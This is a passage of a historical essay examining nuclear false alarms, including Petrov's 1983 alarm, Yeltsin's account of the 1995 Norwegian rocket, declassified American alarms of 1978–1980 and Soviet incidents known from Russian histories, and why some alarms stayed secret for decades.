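The defence minister, Dmitry Ustinov, ordered a commission to investigate Petrov's alarm, and Valentin Varennikov, a first deputy chief of the General Staff, chaired it. Votintsev told *Krasnaya Zvezda* that he was one of Varennikov's two deputies and that the other was Anatoly Savin, the general designer of the satellite system that had failed. He left this out of his *Pravda* interview.

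Petrov recalled that Votintsev praised him immediately after the alarm. Investigators then pressed him hard about why he had not written down the details at once. Russia Matters mentions only this questioning, though later retellings often say he was reprimanded over the log. According to Forden and colleagues, Petrov believed the investigators wanted to make him a scapegoat, because blaming human error was easier than admitting that the system had flaws and had gone into service too early.

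He did not expect a reward. In a 2004 interview he said that if he had received one, "someone would have had to take the rap" for the fault. The people most likely to be blamed were the influential scientists who had designed the system.

Votintsev's account fits this fairly well. He was in the room when Varennikov reported to Ustinov, and says that relations between the minister and the General Staff were visibly strained. He says Ustinov nevertheless accepted the report without questions and without "organizational conclusions", the Soviet expression for dismissals and other penalties. Votintsev thought the minister understood how difficult the satellites were to build. The designers may still have faced some criticism, since the semi-official history mentions a stern conversation between Ustinov and the system's chief designer. Votintsev does not mention the questioning of Petrov, but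 as deputy chairman of the commission he had an obvious reason not to, so his silence is weak evidence against Petrov's version.

The investigation did lead engineers to rewrite the program to filter out reflected sunlight. The next year, Forden and colleagues write, the Soviet Union apparently began keeping a satellite in a fixed position over the eastern Atlantic. It could see the American missile fields from a second angle, so at least one of the two views would always be free of reflections.

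### How the story grew

Almost everything known about the control room that night comes from Petrov. Hoffman interviewed him (the latest interview Podvig cites was in January 2006) and told the story in *The Dead Hand* (2009), on which most later accounts depend. Votintsev's account is the best independent check on Petrov's, because Votintsev knew the case from the commission. The two men disagree on two important points.

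The accounts differ first on how large the attack appeared to be. Votintsev spoke of a massive launch, while Petrov counted five missiles and doubted the alarm partly because there were so few. Votintsev may have been thinking of the label on the alarm, since Soviet computers sorted warnings into categories that included "a single target" and "a massive launch". If he wasn't, Petrov is the better witness, because he was looking at the screens.

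They also disagree about how far the alarm travelled. Votintsev said that Petrov had kept the false information from reaching even the next command post. Podvig's view is that the General Staff already had it, and the article by Forden and colleagues gives a reason to prefer this view. In Petrov's later account, the General Staff seems to have been calling him to ask for more information, which it would have had little reason to do if it had received nothing. A few answers later, Votintsev himself said that the next command post was fully automatic and sent warnings immediately to the high command. Perhaps both men were partly right, and the signal went up without Petrov's involvement but he withheld his confirmation.

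Votintsev was not consistent about the danger either. He corrected *Pravda*'s interviewer for suggesting that peace had hung by a thread. He gave a more dramatic version, the one that spread, in the conversation that Pozdeev reproduces. There he says that the country's leaders could have ordered a strike on the United States by mistake, which would have meant general nuclear war, and that Petrov had sensed the error by "some sixth sense".

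In 2000 Forden and colleagues called the incident "all but disastrous" and counted Petrov, who was then living outside Moscow on a small military pension, among the unsung heroes of the Cold War. He later received awards in the United States and Germany, including the Dresden Prize in February 2013, and a 2014 documentary about his decision was titled *The Man Who Saved the World*. In 2018 Russia Matters wrote that a Soviet counter-strike would have been "the natural response" to the alarm and that Petrov's decision had prevented it. Petrov himself had said in 2004 that foreigners tended to exaggerate his heroism and that he had only been in the right place at the right moment. He died in 2017, aged 77, but the news did not become widely known until about four months later.

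Podvig endorsed the phrase "all but disastrous" in 2000, but in 2025 he wrote that the danger of the incident is "somewhat exaggerated". He does not dispute what Petrov did, but argues that officers at the higher command posts would probably have recognised the alarm as false without Petrov's report, and that there is no evidence that the General Staff was considering acting on it. Even if the General Staff had acted, at that stage it could only have arranged the preliminary command, which was not an order to launch.

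Petrov could testify only about his own control room. The popular claim that he prevented a war depends on what other people would have done if he had called the attack real, and he was in no position to know that. Later writers filled this gap, usually by assuming that Soviet missiles were ready to launch as soon as a warning arrived. Podvig's version has a similar gap, because he cites no recollections from anyone who was on duty at the General Staff that night. Since the Soviet record is so thin, the lack of evidence that officers took the alarm seriously is only modest evidence that they did not.

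## Was Yeltsin's account of the 1995 rocket alarm true?

Yeltsin's account was probably only partly true. Russian warning radars did detect a research rocket from Norway on 25 January 1995, and by all indications the system raised an alarm. But he probably didn't use his nuclear briefcase, the Cheget, during the flight. Much of the evidence that he did traces back to his own remarks the next day, when he badly needed to show that his army worked.

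The rocket, a four-stage Black Brant XII carrying instruments to study the northern lights, took off from Andøya in northern Norway at 06:24 GMT, or 9:24 a.m. in Moscow. According to Podvig, it flew towards the North Pole and climbed to about 1,500 kilometres, which brought it into view of the radar at Olenegorsk, on Russia's Kola peninsula. *How Boris saved the Kremlin* (Higgins, 1995), an article for the London *Independent*, reported that the flight lasted 23 minutes and ended in the sea, as planned.

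### A shoot-down that never happened

The first public report of the incident was false. That afternoon Interfax, a Russian news agency, announced that air defences had shot down a rocket fired from northern Europe. Its source was in the defence ministry, but Russia had no missile defences in the region that could have shot down the rocket. Reuters issued a bulletin, shares fell on Wall Street and currency traders bought dollars. A Norwegian bank rang Kalbjorn Adolssen, the head of the Andøya range, to ask whether he was responsible. Interfax withdrew the story about an hour later and blamed a senior military source.

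Russian officials played the matter down at first. Barber (1995), in *Arctic island puts world on war alert*, reported the next morning that a government spokesman, Valery Grishin, had said that the "missile" was a civilian research rocket and that Norway had supplied the details in advance. Russia's new ambassador to Oslo called the affair a misunderstanding. The newspapers did not quote either man mentioning a nuclear alert.

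Yeltsin revived the story on 26 January, as he began a day trip to Lipetsk. "I indeed yesterday used for the first time my 'black' suitcase," he told Interfax, in the translation printed in The Moscow Times' *Yeltsin Used Hot Line to Track Path Of Missile*. He said the suitcase had instantly connected him with the defence minister and the generals he needed, and that they had tracked the rocket throughout its flight. He added that somebody had perhaps decided to test Russia because the media kept saying its army was weak.

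This was a smaller claim than the one that later made the incident famous. Yeltsin described a conference call, but he did not say that he had believed Russia was under attack or that anyone had discussed firing back. The Moscow Times was not sure that the suitcase he meant was the nuclear one.

Some of what he said is hard to believe. He called the rocket "not so big", but it was 21 metres long, weighed about six tons and was much larger than anything Norway had launched from Andøya before. He said he had followed it from the beginning, but to do that he would have had to join the call almost as soon as the radar picked it up. He also said that the military had known within a minute where the rocket would come down. If so, they had little reason to call him. Yeltsin may only have been imprecise, but the account reads more like praise for the armed forces than a memory of an emergency.

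### Where Norway's warning stopped

Norway had told Russia about the launch five weeks earlier. On 21 December 1994 its foreign ministry sent a note to all the embassies in Oslo. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2005), Podvig's website, later published the text. The ministry announced that three rockets, including one Black Brant XII, would be launched between 15 January and 10 February, between 5 a.m. and noon. It gave coordinates for where each stage would fall, the last in the Arctic Ocean north of Svalbard. It asked the embassies to inform their national authorities and said no reply was necessary, so Norway could not know whether the information had arrived.

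Norway also put a notice on the international air traffic control network and, on launch day, broadcast the time and place on shipping frequencies. A Russian scientist was visiting the range that morning.

To reach the radar crew, the note would have had to go from the Russian embassy in Oslo to officials in Moscow, then to the military and down to the warning troops. Sources disagree about where it stopped. Chatham House, a London policy institute, cites one claim that an error at the Russian foreign ministry kept it from the General Staff, and another, from the American senator Pat Roberts, that it got lost in the mail. The Nuclear Museum blames a bureaucratic error and says the message never reached Russian officials. Grishin's statement seems to contradict this, since he knew about the notice within hours of the launch. But he could have learned of it from the Norwegians, who were explaining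 themselves to everyone that afternoon.

Podvig thinks it most likely that the radar operators, and perhaps their command centre, never received the notice. In 2005 he suggested another possibility, that somebody had registered it properly but nobody had realised how big this rocket would be. Norway had launched more than 600 rockets from Andøya without trouble, and the notice would have been easy to file with the rest. Radar officers needed to know how the rocket would look as it climbed, but the notice said only that the Black Brant had four stages and gave no size, height or speed. Norway had written it mainly for ships avoiding falling debris.

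Podvig writes that Norway updated its notification procedures afterwards, though he does not describe the changes. The existing Soviet-American agreement on announcing missile launches had not covered a scientific rocket.

### The case for the briefcase

Of the three men who had a Cheget, only Yeltsin is on record as saying he used it that day. The other two were the defence minister, Pavel Grachev, and the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Kolesnikov. Kolesnikov boasted that three separate stations had tracked the rocket, but he does not mention a briefcase in the remarks Higgins quotes.

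Several people who knew the field accepted the story, and some added details that Yeltsin did not give. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) collects their accounts. Nikolai Sokov, who worked in the Russian foreign ministry until 1992, wrote in 1997 that computers had classified the rocket as a combat missile and automatically alerted every level up to Yeltsin's briefcase. Officers then assessed the situation and lowered the alert within minutes, and it reportedly never reached the launch crews. The journalist David Hoffman wrote in 1998 that the alert went off on all three briefcases. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age". A history page from EUCOM, the American military command for Europe, also describes the briefcase being brought to Yeltsin.

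In Sokov's version, a signal would have appeared on Yeltsin's terminal and then gone away, without anyone having to decide to disturb him. This fits what is known of the system better than the popular picture of Yeltsin with his finger over a button. However, Sokov had left the ministry more than two years before the launch, and his "reportedly" suggests that he had at least part of the story second-hand.

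Even a single missile could have alarmed Russia, because its planners had considered that one American Trident, launched from a submarine, might explode at high altitude to disable their radars before a larger attack. In 2014 the Russian army newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* wrote that the rocket's path had resembled a Trident's. The newspaper presented the incident as a proud moment for the radar station at Pechora and wrote that the world had been at risk of a nuclear exchange. But it cited only Yeltsin's announcement for the briefcase, so it does not independently confirm that part of his account.

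Podvig once accepted much of the standard account. Ten years after the launch, he wrote in a PONARS Eurasia memo, *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch*, that the alarm had apparently gone all the way up the chain of command before the military identified the rocket as harmless.

### The case against it

By 2020 Podvig thought it highly unlikely that the alarm had reached Yeltsin. He told Russia Matters that it had probably got as far as the command centre of the early-warning army, and that people who knew the system well had been very confident that the incident was not serious. In his 2025 paper he adds that no disinterested, knowledgeable source has confirmed that anyone activated the terminals on 25 January. He cites a 2015 report by the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas on an oral-history workshop about the incident.

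The people most likely to know what happened were the three men with terminals and the officers around them, and all of them had some interest in how the story sounded. Podvig is right to discount them, but that may leave few informed witnesses. The lack of disinterested confirmation is therefore weaker evidence against Yeltsin's account than it first appears.

Podvig also cites a message that Bruce Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command, sent him in January 2014 as evidence that somebody demonstrated the Cheget to Yeltsin on the day after the launch. Such a demonstration would explain why Yeltsin was talking about the briefcase that day. But Podvig does not explain how Blair knew, and the timing is tight. Yeltsin gave his interview at the start of the Lipetsk trip, so the demonstration could be the source of his story only if it took place that morning or on the way there. That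 is possible, since the briefcase travelled with him.

The size of the apparent attack also counts against Yeltsin's account. Podvig thinks only certain alarms, such as a "massive launch", may have been passed up the chain of command automatically, and one rocket would presumably have been classed as a "single target". The rocket was also heading away from Russia. Officers at the warning station told the newspaper *Izvestia* in 1997 that they had quickly worked out that it was flying towards Spitsbergen and that the situation "required no extraordinary actions". They too had a reputation to protect, but the rocket's actual course supports what they said.

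### The war in Chechnya

People suspected from the beginning that Yeltsin had a political motive. Russian troops were fighting a badly prepared war in the breakaway republic of Chechnya, and the army's leaders were being heavily criticised at home. Diplomats in Moscow noticed that Yeltsin hinted at foreign mischief but did not protest to Norway, which suggested that he was speaking to a Russian audience. On 27 January Veronika Kutsilo wrote in the Moscow newspaper *Kommersant* that the rocket had come in "quite handy", because it let Yeltsin remind the world of a half-forgotten nuclear briefcase. A week later Higgins reported that some Western military observers in Moscow thought he might have invented the briefcase story to make the West nervous.

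Yeltsin's spokesman admitted that the trip to Lipetsk was meant to get away from the clamour over Chechnya, according to *Yeltsin goes to the provinces for reassurance* (Higgins, 1995). The president visited a sausage factory and a steelworks, and assured everyone that "the little bag" was always at his side.

*Izvestia*'s sources said in 1997 that there had been a proposal to put the warning troops under the commander of the missile forces, and that the rocket gave the troops a chance to show Yeltsin how important they were and delay the change. This motive could explain why somebody would stage a demonstration for him. If somebody did, Yeltsin may have misunderstood or embellished what he saw rather than made it up.

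Yeltsin's motive explains why he spoke and makes his word weaker evidence, but it doesn't prove that the story was false. He would have had the same reasons to talk about the briefcase if he really had used it.

Records could probably settle whether Yeltsin's account was true. The General Staff's duty log for the half hour after 9:24 should show whether anyone opened the network that connects the three terminals. The officer who carried Yeltsin's briefcase would know whether it had signalled, and whether anybody gave a demonstration the next day. Yeltsin mentioned in Lipetsk that his Security Council had met on the day of the launch. If he had just been through the first nuclear alert of his presidency, the minutes should contain some trace of it, and finding none would count heavily against his account.

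### How the danger grew

In February 1995 Higgins wrote in the *Independent* that neither Russia nor the world had ever been in real danger. Less than five years later, Crawshaw (1999) wrote in the same newspaper, in *150 SECONDS FROM ARMAGEDDON*, that the world had come within two and a half minutes of accidental nuclear war. In 2013 the arms control writer Joseph Cirincione said he believed that senior officers had told Yeltsin he had to launch. Smithsonian Magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a US Missile* adds that submarine commanders were ordered to prepare a nuclear response, and describes the briefcase as holding the launch codes.

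These additions go well beyond what Yeltsin claimed, and some don't fit how the Russian system works. Even with the briefcases open, the leaders could at that stage have sent only the preliminary command, and Podvig knows of no account in which they did. NTI's *Russian President alerted of a nuclear missile heading toward Russian soil* gets basic facts wrong. It dates the launch to 25 June, attributes the rocket to the United States alone and says Yeltsin defied protocol by not believing in the attack.

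The best-supported version is that a radar detected the rocket, the system raised an alarm, and news of it reached some command centre in Moscow. There is no good reason to list it among the false alarms that reached a head of state in time for him to act. Yeltsin's announcement made the alarm look more serious than it probably was, whereas secrecy hid the American alert of 28 May 1980 for decades.

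## Which false alarms stayed secret for decades?

An American false alarm on 21 June 1978 stayed secret for more than thirty-five years, until November 2013, the longest known delay. False warnings from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 were almost unknown until 1993, and two Soviet alarms, from January 1978 and March 1979, seem to have first appeared in print in 2003. A published Senate report listed the American alarms of October 1979 and March 1980 within about a year, but it left out much of what had happened.

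Most of the American details come from papers that government officials wrote within hours or days of the alarms. The Soviet alarms became public roughly 25 years after they happened, through books about the country's nuclear and warning forces. Historians have almost no files to check those books against.

### Odom's notes

The June 1978 alarm is in the files because Brzezinski asked for "a short note" about it, and Odom answered with one paragraph. The radar at fault was PARCS, which would detect missiles only late in their flight. Odom's note ends, "This is the third such Threat Assessment Call this year."

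Two other conferences had therefore taken place since January. Odom does not give their dates or causes, and the list in the Senate report by Hart and Goldwater starts in 1979, too late to include them. The two conferences may not have been about false alarms. A conference could also follow a real launch, as one did in March 1980, and by "such" Odom may have meant only a conference of the same type.

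Odom described another case in the memo he wrote to Brzezinski on 3 October 1979, after the alarm at the Mount Hebo radar in Oregon. A few weeks earlier, PARCS had reported a track with "high confidence". The military's operations staff later reported that the radar had tracked a space object falling out of orbit. Odom covers the case in three sentences and doesn't say whether anyone held a conference. The case is not on Hart and Goldwater's list. Duty officers probably settled it at a lower level, but if they did convene a Threat Assessment Conference, the senators' list is incomplete.

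Historians know about both cases because Odom, an assistant to Brzezinski, wrote to him about the conference calls. Odom had joined the calls through a White House switchboard and found at least one of them chilling. If he had reported them only in person, he would have left no record. All the documents in the National Security Archive's 2022 release come from the Carter presidential library.

This is probably one reason why the lesser American alarms cluster in Carter's presidency. NORAD's troublesome new computers may be another, but the false reports in June 1978 and October 1979 came from radars.

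Some false alarms may have left no records for declassification to reveal. NORAD spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that a computer or a piece of communications equipment might send out false information two or three times a year, but that nobody had kept records of these incidents before June 1980. This cannot be entirely true, because the Joint Chiefs of Staff had memos about the two test errors of March 1980, but NORAD may still have kept no regular log.

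### What the Senate report left out

Hart and Goldwater mentioned the Mount Hebo alarm in one sentence, attributing it to the falling rocket body. Their report is dated 9 October 1980, so the alarm was public within about a year.

Odom's memos add that one of three radars on the West Coast indicated that a submarine had launched a missile, which would come down 150 nautical miles off the Oregon coast. NORAD repeatedly said on the line that it had high confidence in the system. The Pentagon's duty officer considered a NUCFLASH call, perhaps because a single missile heading for open sea made little sense as an attack. Such calls were meant for accidental or unexplained launches, and this one would have brought in Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs as well as Brzezinski. While he was considering it, the predicted time of impact passed and no second radar confirmed the track, so he did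 not make the call.

Washington and Moscow signed an agreement on NUCFLASH messages in September 1976, and it took effect the following March. According to the Archive, the agreement may have been entirely secret until the Carter library released it in 2013.

The cause of the Mount Hebo alarm is less certain than the Senate report suggests. Two days after the alarm, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that investigators had found no sign of a malfunction. A falling Soviet space object had seemed a possible cause, but further investigation had made it "less probable", and the radar's software was supposed to distinguish such objects from missiles. Odom thought the cause might remain "indefinitely uncertain".

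A year later the senators stated as fact that the rocket body was the cause, and the National Security Archive's caption to its picture of the station also attributes the alarm to a space object. Neither explains what had changed. The senators had another year's work to draw on and access to secret material, so they are probably right. The explanation is also plausible because PARCS had tracked a real falling object only weeks before. But somebody compiling a list for the senators may have just chosen the best guess available.

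The March 1980 alarm became public even sooner, within seven months. Hart and Goldwater attributed it to the "unusual threat fan" of one of the four Soviet missiles. A threat fan is the area where a missile might land, estimated from the first part of its flight. They did not mention any American reaction.

Odom recorded that in March 1980 Strategic Air Command changed its readiness at 9:30 p.m., two minutes before the telephone conference began, and that the president's emergency command aircraft started to roll as the conference opened. He does not say what the change in readiness involved. The senators may have left this out of their published list only to keep the entry short, since the same report describes the June bomber alerts in some detail. But anyone who relied on the list would have thought the March incident was only a brief telephone call about a Soviet exercise.

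The two accounts also differ on smaller points. Odom mentions two missiles, not four, perhaps because only two tracks came up on the call. He dates the conference to the evening of 14 March, while the Senate report gives 15 March, which it already was by Greenwich time. Someone listing false alarms from both sources could easily count this one twice.

### Cuba, and the years around it

The political scientist Scott Sagan made the false warnings during the Cuban missile crisis more widely known in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. The National Security Archive cites the book for several such episodes in October 1962, some involving NORAD, and writes that they were "virtually unknown for many years". If the book was the first public account, the delay was about 31 years. But "virtually unknown" could also mean that there was an earlier mention few people noticed, as happened with Petrov's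 alarm.

These warnings matter more than their place in most lists suggests. According to Podvig, Soviet officers could dismiss false alarms partly because they expected a nuclear war to come only after a long crisis or a conventional war, so an attack without either did not seem credible. Petrov reasoned this way in 1983. American officers in October 1962 could not have done so, because they were already in the kind of crisis in which people expected a nuclear war to start. They might have believed a weak warning that officers would have dismissed in a quieter year.

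An older alarm came from the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, a chain of radars that watched the northern approaches. In October 1960 its new radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon and reported a missile attack, but officers quickly understood that the report was false. The Archive's source is a top secret history that the Institute for Defense Analyses wrote in 1975. That classification does not show that the alarm itself was secret, and newspapers could have reported it at the time.

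The American record is nearly blank for about fifteen years after October 1962. The Archive wrote in 2012 that whether there were significant incidents in the years after the crisis "remains to be learned". Its 2022 release added the conference of June 1978 but did not fill the gap. The United States had missile-warning radars throughout this time and was preparing its first warning satellites by the end of the 1960s, so it would be surprising if there had been no incidents. The record is sparse again after June 1980. Bruce Blair, a specialist on nuclear command, wrote in the early 1990s that failures of the warning system had continued but had not triggered alerts.

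### Three Russian histories

Soviet officers had no files like Odom's to leave behind. General V. M. Smirnov commanded Russia's missile and space defence forces from 1992 to 2001 and wrote the foreword to Pozdeev's book about General Votintsev. He says there that Votintsev kept no diary and that the secrecy of the service ruled out the kind of record a biographer would want. Smirnov considers Votintsev's 1993 memoirs perhaps the first honest account.

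Three useful books came out in 2003, ten years after those memoirs. Mikhail Pervov published a history of how Russia built its missile and space defences, and N. G. Zavaliy published a volume of historical essays on the same forces. Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet missile officer, wrote *C3*, an English-language study of nuclear command and control. Most of what can be said about the lesser Soviet alarms depends on these books, and most English-speaking readers know the two Russian ones only through Podvig.

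Pervov describes the alarm of 13 January 1978. A senior Communist Party official was visiting a warning radar in the Far East. To show him the system at work, the commander ran the combat computer in training mode without telling the headquarters of his division or of the early-warning army. The training data showed missiles coming from China, and the alarm went out to every higher command post, including the General Staff's. The army's command centre cancelled it about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land.

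GlobalSecurity's *Soviet / Russian False Alarms* gives almost the same account. It places the alarm at the Irkutsk radar at 9:08 a.m. and identifies the guest as the Central Committee secretary responsible for defence. But it says the staff were running the simulator to prepare for the visit, so the secretary may not have been there yet. Irkutsk is in eastern Siberia, so Podvig is probably using "Far East" loosely.

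Pervov also describes the alarm of March 1979, in which a computer treated a calibration trajectory, the path of an imaginary American missile, as real. According to the GlobalSecurity list, a crew at the warning system's command post was checking the program on a reserve computer and switched the computer to combat mode without waiting to hear that the practice trajectory had been disconnected. The two accounts fit together, but this is weak confirmation because whoever compiled the list may also have used Pervov.

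Neither alarm started the procedure for a retaliatory launch. Both closely resembled the American alarm of November 1979. Between January 1978 and March 1980, practice or test data got into live warning systems at least five times, twice in the Soviet Union and three times in the United States.

In November 1979, Brezhnev protested to Carter that such errors must never happen, but the Soviet General Staff had received a false alarm caused by training data less than two years before, and a Soviet crew had made a similar mistake that March. It is unclear whether Brezhnev knew about either. Vance's adviser Shulman, who that same week raised the possibility of a similar Soviet false alert, apparently did not know that two had already happened.

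### An order that most officers ignored

According to Yarynich, a technical malfunction in the mid-1970s automatically generated an order to go on combat alert and sent it to the command posts of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which ran the Soviet Union's land-based missiles. The order apparently went to the central command post and to those of the missile armies and divisions, about thirty in all. One division put its unit on alert. The officers at all the other posts recognised the order as a mistake and did not carry it out. The episode was not strictly a false alarm, since nobody reported an attack.

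Podvig uses this to show how the command system worked in practice, and it is mostly reassuring. The officers did not treat an order as valid merely because it had arrived through the proper equipment. But they had to depart from standard procedure to ignore it, and Podvig does not say how they knew it was wrong. If they judged it wrong because the day was otherwise calm, they might have responded differently to the same order during a crisis.

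Yarynich calls the order a "preliminary command", but it only raised the alert level, as the military would do in a crisis. Podvig uses the same term for the step that opens the channels for a launch order, and he points out in a footnote that Yarynich means something else by it. A reader who missed the difference might conclude that a machine had taken the first formal step towards launching Soviet missiles.

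### Alarms without dates

Drawing on several pages by Zavaliy about the warning system's troubles, Podvig writes that the literature describes computer and communications breakdowns, as well as natural phenomena that caused errors in both radars and satellites. Podvig also cites Zavaliy as saying that alarms reached the General Staff with some regularity, so there must have been more of these alarms than the few whose dates are now known.

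Another veteran mentions false warnings only while describing how engineers reduced them. Gavrilin (2008), in *Эпоха «классической» ракетно-космической обороны* ("The Era of 'Classical' Missile and Space Defence"), writes that in 1974 the Soviet centre for tracking objects in space was connected to the warning radars. The centre could then catalogue everything in orbit over the country, which let the system reject the tracks of objects that were falling and burning up. He says this made false warnings considerably less likely.

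If so, falling debris must have been a recognised source of false warnings, or at least a serious worry, before 1974. Gavrilin says the first warning complex entered service in 1970. He gives no example from those four years, and he says in the same chapter that the system has provided timely and reliable warning information since 1970.

Books like these are the best sources available, but they are clearly biased. Retired officers and engineers wrote them to honour an achievement that secrecy had hidden for decades. An official of Russia's industry agency introduces Gavrilin's book and praises its balanced treatment of failures. Such writers are likely to include an alarm that makes a good story or led to a better machine, but have less reason to include one that embarrassed a living colleague.

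### The GlobalSecurity list

The GlobalSecurity list would make the Soviet record much fuller if it were reliable. It is anonymous, but somebody probably produced it by putting a Russian text with proper references through translation software and losing the references. Two footnote numbers, 13 and 19, remain in the text without their notes. The list also refers to a Russian general as deputy commander of the troops of "the East Kazakhstan area", which is almost certainly a machine mistranslation of the Russian initials VKO. These can stand for East Kazakhstan Region but here must mean aerospace defence.

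The original may therefore have been a respectable piece of work. Until someone finds it, the following entries rest on the list alone.

| Date | Reported event | Cause given |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July 1978 | The Irkutsk radar's computer warned of a missile attack for 25 seconds | A Chinese test missile was heading for a desert in western China, but the program's outline of Soviet territory did not match the border |
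| 6 April 1980 | The Riga radar sent a warning of strong interference | Noise from the Sun |
| 12 August 1981 | Interference swamped the Murmansk radar | Equipment on a passing satellite, Interkosmos-19 |
| 25 December 1982 | Radars at Sevastopol and Balkhash sent warnings of interference | Noise from the Sun |
| 1984 (no day) | Soviet forces at sea received a false alert, which lasted about 30 minutes | None |
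| September 1985 | The Balkhash radar generated a warning during a Soviet missile test | The missile flew unusually high, and the program for recognising Soviet missiles did not work |
| 2012 | A false launch warning involved the General Staff command post | Programs at two radar sites were inconsistent |
| August 2015 | A Danube-3U radar sent false data to the warning system's command post | Similar to 2012 |

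The entry for July 1978 is the most convincing. It gives the time to the second and attributes the alarm to programmers having simplified the outline of the protected area to save computer memory, which is odd but believable. Someone with access to a technical report could have written it, but the precise details don't prove that the entry is accurate. If it is, the alarm lasted less than half a minute before the program corrected itself.

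The three cases of interference from 1980 to 1982 are plausible but minor, since the stations reported only noise.

The most dramatic entry is for 1984, when Soviet forces at sea supposedly prepared for war and American and Japanese forces then did the same, until somebody noticed the error. The list calls the incident "very poorly attested". An alert on that scale should have left records in Washington, Tokyo and Moscow, so it is best treated as a rumour until one turns up.

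The last two entries would be the most important if true, because they concern the Russian system of recent years. According to the list, S. A. Lobov, the general with the mistranslated title, blamed the 2012 fault on a reorganisation that had abolished the army responsible for missile warning and left the remaining systems poorly coordinated. When the fault came back in 2015, the crews at the two centres were not ready to work together.

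### How complete is the Soviet record?

Podvig calls the Soviet record "fragmentary and incomplete", but he thinks it gives "a fairly high level of confidence that the most serious incidents are known". His remarks about the General Staff imply that many lesser alarms are missing from the record.

He does not fully explain his reasons, but there are some good ones. A serious alarm passed through several command posts, so dozens of officers would have known of it, and many of them have been free to write since the early 1990s. Petrov's alarm also led to a high-level investigation. An event with so many witnesses would be hard to keep out of every memoir for thirty years. The books also include incidents as minor as the mistaken alert order, which suggests that the writers were not hiding everything unflattering.

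Few sources document each event. Podvig cites one page of one book for the alarms of January 1978 and March 1979, and one page of another for the alert order. If Pervov or Yarynich had left out a paragraph, the episode it described might still be unknown. The warning system had also been in service for about eight years before the first false alarm with a known date. It was newest in those years and, until 1974, had no catalogue of falling debris. Perhaps nothing serious happened then, but it is at least as likely that something did and nobody who was there wrote it down.

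Podvig's confidence is also better founded for the lower command posts than for the top. People from the warning forces wrote most of the histories, and they knew which alarms their equipment had produced and when they had cancelled them. Fewer people saw how seriously the General Staff took an alarm, and they have said much less. The most dangerous alarm would be one that officers at the top believed for several minutes, but veterans of the radar stations might remember it as a routine fault.

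Podvig himself writes elsewhere in the paper that some accidents during the transport of nuclear weapons may have gone unreported, and that people discover certain dangerous coincidences only afterwards, "if at all". He knows the sources well and his judgement is reasonable, but it remains an expert's impression because he had no official list to test it against.

The American experience supports him up to a point. Decades of declassification have added several alarms to the list, but none seems to have been as serious as those of November 1979 and June 1980, which newspapers reported within days. The false warnings of the Cuban missile crisis may be an exception, because they came at the most dangerous moment of the Cold War and became public only through a scholar's research.

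### Other nuclear states

The clearest case outside the two superpowers comes from Britain, where an American false alarm, the NORAD error of November 1979, sent Phantom crews to their cockpits.

Podvig's survey covers only the Soviet Union and Russia, and the National Security Archive's releases on false alarms come from American files. The absence of French, Chinese, Indian and Pakistani false alarms from these sources is therefore not evidence that none occurred. China appears in the Soviet record only as the supposed attacker.

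Allied archives may also contain traces of American false alarms that American files lack. NORAD's continuous test message, which filled with false missile counts in June 1980, went to Canadian military headquarters in Ottawa as well as to American command posts. If officers in Ottawa kept a log, it could show faults that NORAD never recorded.

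## What decides whether a false alarm becomes public?

Among the alarms now known, whether aircraft took off is the best predictor of how quickly the public found out. An alarm confined to command posts usually stayed unknown until a later event, such as a Senate inquiry or a retired general's interview, revealed it.

Ten of the alarms appear below, from the shortest disclosure delay to the longest. Each first mention is the earliest anyone has traced, so some of the delays could turn out to be shorter if someone finds an earlier newspaper story.

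| Alarm | First public mention | Delay | Route | Did forces visibly react? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979, US | The same evening | Hours | Pentagon announcement | Yes: ten fighters and the president's command aircraft took off |
| 25 January 1995, Russia | The same afternoon | Hours | Leak to a news agency | None known |
| 3 June 1980, US | 6 June 1980 | 3 days | Newspaper story, then Pentagon confirmation | Yes: bomber crews started engines and a command aircraft took off in the Pacific |
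| 14 March 1980, US | October 1980 | 7 months | Senate inquiry | Slightly: the president's command aircraft began to roll |
| 3 October 1979, US | October 1980 | 1 year | Senate inquiry | None recorded |
| 26 September 1983, USSR | 10 December 1992 | 9 years | Retired general's interview | None known |
| March 1979, USSR | 2003 | 24 years | Russian history book | None known |
| 13 January 1978, USSR | 2003 | 25 years | Russian history book | None known |
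| 28 May 1980, US | March 2012 | Almost 32 years | Declassified papers | No |
| 21 June 1978, US | November 2013 | 35 years | Declassified papers | None recorded |

### Aircraft and witnesses

Aircraft took off during two of the ten alarms, and newspapers reported both within three days. Of the other eight, only the 1995 Norwegian rocket alarm became public that fast. This is probably because many people, including ground crew and neighbours, see a fighter take off, while only a few people, all with security clearances, see a number on a command post's screen.

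Smaller movements were easier to miss. The command aircraft began to roll at half past nine at night in March 1980, and nothing appeared in public for seven months. Brown told Carter in June 1980 that duty officers quickly dismissed most Soviet test launches, but that a few might last long enough, or look odd enough, for Strategic Air Command to alert crews or start engines. Bomber crews often practised starting their engines, so somebody watching from outside the base could hardly have told such an alert from a drill.

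The number of people who knew about an alarm seems to have mattered less than who they were. The Soviet alarm of January 1978 went to every higher command post but did not become public for 25 years, because everyone who received it was bound by the same secrecy. British and Canadian forces were among those who knew about the November 1979 alarm, and someone at a British radar station confirmed it to a Sunday newspaper.

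### Press, parliament and the Soviet collapse

The two longest delays in the table are American, despite the country's free press, because newspapers could not report alarms that nobody had told them about.

Congress did better, but partly by luck. Hart and Goldwater's list of conferences began in January 1979. The alarms of June 1978 and October 1979 were much alike, in that one radar system was at fault, a Threat Assessment Conference was held and no movement of forces was recorded. The October alarm fell within the period the list covered and became public in about a year, while the June alarm came six months too early and did not become public until 2013. The senators were also investigating only because the June 1980 alarms had made the news, so publicity about one alarm can lead to the disclosure of others.

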